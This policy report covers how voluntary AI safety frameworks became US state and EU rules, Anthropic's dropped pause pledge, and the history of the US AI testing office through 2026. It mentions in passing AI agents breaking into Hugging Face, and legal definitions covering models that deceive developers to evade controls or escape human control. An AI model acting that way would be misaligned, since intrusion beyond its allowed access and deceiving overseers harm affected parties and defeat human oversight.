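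Research on subjects other than AI safety suggests that written arguments can change readers' views. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion articles or none. They recruited 3,567 members of the public and 2,169 people in elite occupations, such as journalists, academics and congressional staff. The articles moved readers' views by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, and an effect remained after a month. The elite group changed its views slightly less than the public did.

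None of those five articles was about AI. The researchers also made sure participants saw an argument they might otherwise have ignored, while people outside the study choose their own news and hear replies from the other side. Even a lasting change of half a point may not affect policy if voters care more about prices or immigration.

### Was the slowdown campaign coordinated?

In October 2026, The Stanford Review alleged a jointly planned campaign involving the response to the Hugging Face incident, the July letter and Coxon's resignation. The charge predates these events. Roytburg (2025) reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

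Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the July letter. Encode receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to amuse, the fund recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. It also says that Good Ventures gave Coxon a $20,000 scholarship in 2022.

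Coxon had also prepared for publicity. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his post. When Fox News asked the next day whether he had worked with any third parties, he replied, "Not at all." The news site Pirate Wires later obtained an email from that day in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book an interview for him. Two people told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. DEY. also represents Yudkowsky and works with MIRI.

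According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), Coxon told the *Washington Post* that no organisation had helped promote the announcement before he posted it. He said he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread it afterwards. RedState argues that this does not justify his answer to Fox News, because the question covered the whole process of going public. If Pirate Wires is right about the firm, that criticism is fair. But an email from the day after the post is not evidence that anyone persuaded him to resign or told him what to write.

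The firm is also weak evidence of a link to a single movement. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the firm's clients have included Gebru, one of the best-known critics of warnings about extinction. The article adds that the Pirate Wires report does not challenge what Coxon said about AI.

The Stanford Review infers a plan from the order of events, but the first event was a breach by OpenAI's own agents, which no advocacy group arranged. People who had wanted a slowdown for years could have seen an opportunity and acted quickly, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. The article also says the July letter called on the government to slow AI development, but its signatories asked only for the means to slow it. The long dispute over whether to approach Carlson and Sanders suggests that the movement has several competing strategies.

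Some critics accept part of the allegation without doubting Coxon's sincerity. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, sees a well-organised attempt to manipulate the media but thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt. Alberto considers orchestration irrelevant to whether the risks are real, but it still matters to an official trying to count independent supporters.

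The donors' motives are harder to establish than their payments. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and amuse cites this as a reason to distrust the groups he funds, while conceding that no document shows him directing a post. A slowdown could help Anthropic by holding back its rivals or hurt it by delaying its products. Readers should know about this conflict of interest, but they can't tell from his investment which outcome he expects or wants.

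## How did companies' voluntary safety frameworks become law?

In 2023 a non-profit and an AI company proposed that developers should publish which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Three years later, California, New York and Illinois had put that proposal into statutes, and the European Union had put it into a code of practice. The state laws require companies to publish a safety plan and follow it, but companies can still rewrite their plans. To get these laws passed, legislators dropped almost every provision that would have let a state stop the release of a dangerous model.

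### How an if-then policy works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. METR, then still part of ARC, explained the general idea a week later in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), and credited Paul Christiano with much of the thinking. Under such a policy, a developer states in advance how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections. METR asked for five components:

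- limits: which test results would show that it is unsafe to continue;
- protections: which safeguards the company needs at its present level;
- evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs;
- response: whether it will pause if it cannot improve its safeguards in time;
- accountability: how outsiders can check that it keeps its word, and how it may change the policy.

METR's main example concerns biological weapons. Suppose a developer sets its limit at a model that can guide an untrained person through making one. The developer promises that beyond this limit it will have controls that stop users from getting such help, and security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy.

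In March, tests show that a new model has passed the limit. The controls work, but the security team concludes that a terrorist group could steal the weights. The developer must then secure the weights as well as it can and stop building further models with this ability until its security is good enough. If the controls had failed instead, the developer would have had to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. If both protections had worked, it could have released the model, because the policy limits the danger and not the ability.

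METR hoped this structure would appeal to people who disagreed about the risk. Supporters of a moratorium would get a halt if tests found danger, and sceptics would see development continue if they didn't. METR expected voluntary pledges to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It wanted companies to try the tests and rules first so that governments could later copy working practices and hire experienced people.

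Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, which deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons, without being certain that any model had passed the limit that required it. Anthropic (2026) explains in a review of the policy that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish.

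Anthropic's policy worked inside the company, where uncertainty was a reason to add safeguards. Anthropic had also hoped that passing a limit would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this worked less well because an uncertain result was a weak argument.

### The Seoul commitments and the European code

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. The British and South Korean governments then turned the practice into a joint promise at the Seoul summit. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports that 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks for severe risks. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not.

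The Seoul commitments included a pledge to stop, but each company chose its own thresholds and no one could penalise a company that ignored them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (March 2026), Williams and Freund of GovAI, a British research institute, counted 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic. That is fewer than signed in Seoul, although the 12 include most of the best-known American developers.

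The EU worked toward the same norm but started with a statute. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, but does not specify how. The European Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of a code of practice, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups could comment. The final version came out in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter adopt a framework, decide before proceeding whether a model's risks are acceptable, and report to the Commission's AI Office.

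Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that refuses has to show in some other way that it complies, which is a practical reason to sign. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

In one concession, the drafters moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to a list of optional ones. Four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code therefore follows the narrower usage of "AI safety", and civil rights groups complained that it left out the harms they had worked on. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, also objected that model developers had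 their own workshops with the drafters.

### What California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener tried to write a much stricter version of the norm into law. His bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training began, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the system down. They would also have needed an outside auditor to check their compliance. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

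The bill was sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including a limit on the state's power to sue a company before any harm had occurred. It obtained several of the changes and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

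California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules only for the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also said the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend an alternative. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a prominent critic of the bill.

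Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on that group's report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the sponsors as Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. Supporters included the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, unions, parents' groups and Anthropic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce said they would oppose it unless it changed.

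The committee's analysis says plainly that the authors narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year;
- took away the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers, leaving the Department of Technology to make recommendations;
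- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- let companies send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally, instead of publishing those assessments.

Newsom signed the resulting bill exactly a year after his veto. The main duty left in it was the one closest to existing practice. A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside evaluators, and then comply with it. In the law's findings, the legislature called such frameworks an industry best practice that not all developers followed consistently enough.

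The narrower definitions matter as much as the lower penalties. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model is also reportable if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 but caused no known injuries, so the law probably did not require a report unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

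### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still working on its own bill. The version that passed, written by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for a weaker law, and she agreed to sign only after the legislature's leaders accepted amendments.

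*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) shows how closely the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 follows SB 53. The two laws define catastrophic risk identically and require nearly identical frameworks. The signed version drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and sets maximum penalties at a tenth of those the legislature had passed. Neither law requires developers to run any specific test.

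New York kept some differences from California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with the Department of Financial Services and pay for the office that administers the law. That office can issue regulations, so it may be able to clarify or tighten the requirements without new legislation. California's law doesn't give its Department of Technology the power to issue regulations.

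Illinois then restored independent audits, one of the provisions that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* calls the legislation bipartisan. Companies have until 2028 to prepare for the audits.

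| Text | Main duty | Threshold | Enforcer and penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds | Companies that signed, initially 16 | None | Frameworks due by February 2025 |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Adopt a framework, proceed only if risks are acceptable, report to the AI Office | Signatories with systemic-risk models, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission; under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
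| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Safety protocol, shutdown capability and audits; no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Attorney General; up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Never took effect |
| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | 10²⁶ operations; framework only above $500 million in revenue | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
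| RAISE Act, New York | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; register | As in California, for models developed or operated in New York | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; annual independent audit | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports go to the Attorney General and the state emergency agency; outside auditors check compliance | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

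All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere. That standard will last only if the federal government does not override it.

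### How companies and evaluators shaped the rules

Lab-affiliated groups influenced these texts at several points. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit funded by its members, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks, and helps members share information about threats. SB 53 has given this work some legal weight, because a large developer must explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, and the largest developers can use the Forum to decide what those practices are.

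Company policy teams worked on the bills directly. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a narrower provision, under which California may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

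OpenAI clashed openly with Encode, a small non-profit and one of the sponsors of SB 53, which would regulate the company. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that summer with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had supported Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company.

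Evaluators have a less visible influence. METR helped design companies' safety policies, and its *Published company policies* collects them so that outsiders can compare and criticise them. METR also offers to help companies that are considering adopting one. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to test unreleased models may hesitate to publish a harsh judgement, because the company could refuse access next time.

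Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which says the company should not choose external reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. It also rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic still selects the reviewers, and the field is so small that few qualified people may meet the requirements.

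The state laws do little to reduce this dependence. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to let any take part. Removing contractors from the whistleblower section also left outside testers and auditors without its protection. An employee responsible for safety who reports a serious danger to the Attorney General has a legal remedy against retaliation, but an outside evaluator who reports the same danger might lose the contract and have no remedy under that section.

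### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by the regulated industry, or part of it, to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics with very different politics share some of this suspicion, including Deborah Raji, who had feared that licences would protect the leading companies. Their argument has four premises:

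1. Leading companies, and groups that depend on them, wrote the norm.
2. Legislators turned it into law largely as they found it, so those companies already comply.
3. Smaller rivals find compliance harder, which protects the leaders from competition.
4. A mild law also protects the leaders from a stricter one, because politicians can say that they have dealt with the problem.

If all four are true, the laws benefit the leading companies more than the public.

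The record supports the claim about authorship, though METR and Christiano contributed much of the original idea. It also largely supports the claim that companies already complied. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Legislators did add provisions, such as incident reports to the state, penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers.

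The claim that the law was designed to keep out smaller rivals is much weaker, because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need a framework. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each release, such as the date and intended uses. Trade groups objected to the exemption for smaller companies in their letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

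Defenders add that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and that the industry's trade groups resisted SB 53 even after lawmakers had weakened it. Most of the leading companies apparently did not think the rules favored them. This is a good reply to the claim that the industry as a whole designed the laws to exclude competitors. It does not refute the claim that a mild law can keep out a stricter one, because the companies' opposition also made the law mild. Companies that fight a bill and companies that offer qualified support can both weaken it, without any agreement between them.

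Later events count partly against that claim too. If SB 53 had satisfied politicians, Illinois would have had little reason to require audits nine months later. So far, other states seem to have used the mild law as a starting point. New York fits the critics' account better, since SB 53 gave Hochul a ready alternative to the stricter bill awaiting her signature.

Anthropic's support also has a simpler explanation than capture. A company that already pays for tests and reports gains if its rivals have to pay for them too. The public also gains if the tests are useful. But a company has this incentive only for precautions it already takes, so it may not support a law requiring others that it would find expensive.

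### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the general promise, made in earlier versions, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Some supporters had valued RSPs mainly for this kind of promise. The 2023 forum post *RSPs are pauses done right*, for example, had recommended RSPs to people campaigning for a pause, as a more concrete proposal than their own.

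Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also come to think that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting model weights from the most capable governments. It had expected more help from governments, but found that they now cared more about competitiveness and growth. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes, it blamed heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation.

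The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or until the lead disappears. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can already make that argument and Anthropic has to catch up. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor keeps pace with Anthropic. The old pledge would have mattered most in that case, because competitive pressure would be strong and a pause would set Anthropic back the most.

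In exchange, the company promised more disclosure. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. It will also publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must explain this, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only if a model could greatly accelerate research in fields such as AI and the company has removed important information from the public report.

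METR had foreseen the problem in 2023. It suggested that companies reserve the right to continue if reckless rivals made a pause pointless, provided the companies told their staff, board and government that their own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", and its second broadened this to cover rivals that reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The second policy also doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. Well before 2026, therefore, the pledge was weaker than many readers believed.

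Reactions varied with how much people had trusted the pledge. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any company's safety promises. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but decided that an honest policy was better than a pledge the company would not keep. They said the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the extra disclosure.

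Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place but gave up a promise about future models, which had demanded little of it while the dangers remained distant. Voluntary norms often have this weakness. A company can easily adopt one years before it has to make a sacrifice, and by the time it does, its rivals and investors may be much less patient.

### Would the new laws have kept the pledge in place?

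SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic changed its RSP, and the law did not prevent the change. Anthropic had prepared a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. When it announced that framework, it described the RSP as its voluntary policy, which could go beyond the law or differ from it. Under this arrangement, the legal duty to follow a published framework applied to the compliance document, while the pause pledge was in the RSP.

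Combining the two documents would have made little difference. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a company sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but it does not require a promise to stop. A company that makes such a promise can later remove it without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers often revise their frameworks, and Anthropic lists three further versions of its RSP in April and May 2026.

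Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", and it does. A company may not ignore its published framework or make materially false statements about complying with it. If Anthropic had kept the pledge in its legal framework and released a dangerous model anyway, the Attorney General could have sued. Anthropic instead announced and explained the change, which is roughly what SB 53 would have required.

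The penalties might not deter a company that openly chose to break its plan. California's $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that needs a framework. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%, while the European maximum would be 3%, or $300 million. A delay of even a few weeks could cost such a company much more than California's fine, although a lawsuit would damage its reputation and might reveal embarrassing documents.

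New York's law has much the same gap, because it copies California's rules on changing a framework. Illinois's auditors will make it harder for a company to claim falsely that it follows its plan. But Levi and colleagues describe the audit as a check on compliance, and a company that has deleted a promise no longer has to comply with it. An auditor could also confirm that a company followed every procedure in its plan even if the plan was weak.

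The European rules come closest to protecting the substance of the pledge. A company that signed the code has agreed to proceed only if it finds a model's systemic risks acceptable, and it cannot cancel that agreement by editing its own voluntary policy. It still writes its own definition of "acceptable", but it has to justify that definition to the AI Office. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. How far it would use these powers against a major American company depends on politics as much as law.

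In the United States, the bans on unreasonably risky releases in SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE would have helped most. They would have preserved only part of the pledge, because neither would always have stopped a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally. But a company could not have escaped them by rewriting its own policy. A legislature that did not want to revive such a ban could require a waiting period before a weaker plan takes effect, or require an auditor to publish an opinion on the change. The compulsory outside tests that Dario Amodei has proposed would go further, because the company would no longer judge whether its own model had passed.

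## What survived the change of government in the United States?

Donald Trump ended the main federal duty on AI developers on his first day back in office, but he kept the office that tests their models. The office has continued testing under two new names, with a narrower mandate and less freedom to publish. In 2026, after more than a year of rejecting Joe Biden's approach, the administration built its own system for examining models before release, citing national security. By early December 2026, Congress appeared not to have passed any of the bills that would make the testing office permanent.

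### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, on subjects from civil rights to visas for AI specialists. Its main requirement for companies was that anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Companies did not have to wait for a reply, and the order gave no official the power to block a release.

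Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president collect information from industry for national defence. The Act allows such demands but does not require them, so the reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but it never issued the final version. A final regulation would probably have lasted longer, because an agency usually has to propose a repeal and consider public comments before it can drop a rule.

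Other parts of the order rested on statutes that give agencies duties regardless of who is president. A law from the last weeks of Trump's first term directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to develop ways of measuring AI systems and a voluntary framework for managing their risks. A 2022 law requires agencies to list their own uses of AI. Both duties survived. The new administration also chose to keep the chief AI officers whom Biden had placed in federal agencies, though it rewrote their instructions.

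The US AI Safety Institute had no such protection. The Commerce Department announced it two days after Biden signed the order and housed it inside NIST, but Congress never passed a law establishing it. Revoking the order did not abolish the institute, but it left the next commerce secretary free to close it, rename it or change its work.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The institute's prospects looked poor at first. Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) reports that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. The government also left the institute out of the Paris summit in February 2025.

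In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft announcement that gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. The planned name changed again within days, and on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports his complaint that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A week earlier he had sounded friendlier to the institute's purpose. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him saying that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", though the government would not regulate it.

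The new mandate kept the core of the old one. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, which the innovation policy organisation SSTI reproduced, CAISI was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Biden had given the institute almost the same role in a national security memorandum in October 2024. CAISI would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangerous abilities.

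CAISI's list of dangers became shorter, however. Biden's order had named three abilities that made a model a serious risk: helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control through deception. CAISI was told to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and its mandate did not mention loss of control. It also received new tasks that suited an administration worried about China, which were to compare American models with foreign ones, look for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

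Some advocates of AI safety welcomed the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes the response of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission with support from both parties. This was partly tactical, since the group wanted the administration to think of the centre as its own, but it was also a fair description of the testing. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the institute in August 2024 outlasted the renaming, and CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

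CAISI also kept some of its best-known experts. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, was still its head of AI safety in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI had less than a third as many staff as its British counterpart.

The change of government made little difference to the budget. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in 2024 and up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the total for 2026 to about $15 million. (Comparisons with Britain vary because some include the loan and others do not.)

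### The case for keeping it

Before the 2024 election, companies and safety groups had defended the institute together. That October more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the leaders of Congress to establish it by law before the end of the year. A Senate committee had already approved a bill that would have done so, but neither chamber passed it.

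After the election, supporters talked less about safety and more about security and competition with China. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 helped them because it gave CAISI tasks that the new administration had itself chosen. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sorted these tasks into four groups: bringing experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring new models, and sharing the results with industry and other countries. However, the plan only made recommendations and provided no funding.

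IFP estimated that a limited CAISI, running basic tests and setting a few standards, would need $26 million a year, and that one able to carry out every task would need up to $84 million. About $52 million of the larger sum would pay for the four groups of tasks, and the rest would go to support staff, overheads, contractors and computing power. IFP compared the $84 million to the price of one F-35 fighter jet. It also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million to devote the same share of its budget to testing as Britain does.

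These figures are rough. IFP applied one senior salary to all staff, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of the most experienced researchers. It also consulted people at evaluation organisations, who may favour more evaluation. But a costed proposal gives a congressional aide a number to put in a bill and shows what the money would buy. IFP also listed several ways to fund the proposal without new legislation, including moving funds within NIST and borrowing specialists under the personnel law that some fellowships use.

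IFP is close to the philanthropists who fund AI safety. Caleb Watney, one of its founders, now directs public policy at Coefficient Giving. The case for CAISI also came from outside that network. Goldman reports that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, also considered CAISI underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

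MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, telling a hearing in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that Congress should write CAISI into law. He wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he regarded as NIST's real strength. At that point the White House supported the office but showed little interest in its tests.

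### How the administration returned to testing

That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. IFP describes an improvised response in which the White House hurriedly formed a task force and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends critical infrastructure against hackers, still could not use the model. In May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to members of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

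The administration was in an open dispute with Anthropic at the time, and had labelled the company a national security threat for refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Unnamed officials told reporters they had not known about the appointment. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

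David Sacks, the White House adviser most closely associated with opposition to AI regulation, had left his post by early May, but Transformer lists him among the people who still influenced the president that summer.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require new models to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, called this a complete reversal for a team that had opposed any regulation. She feared that the White House would use evaluations as a political tool. CAISI had just announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the Commerce Department removed the details from its website later that month without giving a reason.

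The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder than Hassett had suggested. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order ruled out compulsory licences or permits.

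Biden's order had required companies to report their own test results but not to give officials access to their models. Trump's order let the government examine models itself, but only if the company agreed. It also gave security officials the leading role. The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) would develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

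In the same period the government did prevent the use of some models, by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and by delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Biden's order had given officials no such power, but the Commerce Department already had authority over exports. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the Anthropic model could do, and CAISI apparently tested it a few days before it went offline. Transformer's account suggests that these findings had little effect, because the outcome depended on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A company would have struggled to tell from this episode which test results would get its next model blocked.

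In June the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in a letter his office released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the NSA's classified work but asked them to let CAISI publish whatever it could. He praised CAISI's research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. By August others in Congress were also asking why the reports had stopped.

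The halt was either partial or delayed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. This points to a drawback of defending CAISI on grounds of security and competition, which favour publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models but can also justify keeping quiet about those of American ones.

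Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). His successor was Arvind Raman, who runs NIST and also became CAISI's acting director (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*). In August the White House finalised the voluntary framework for testing hacking abilities.

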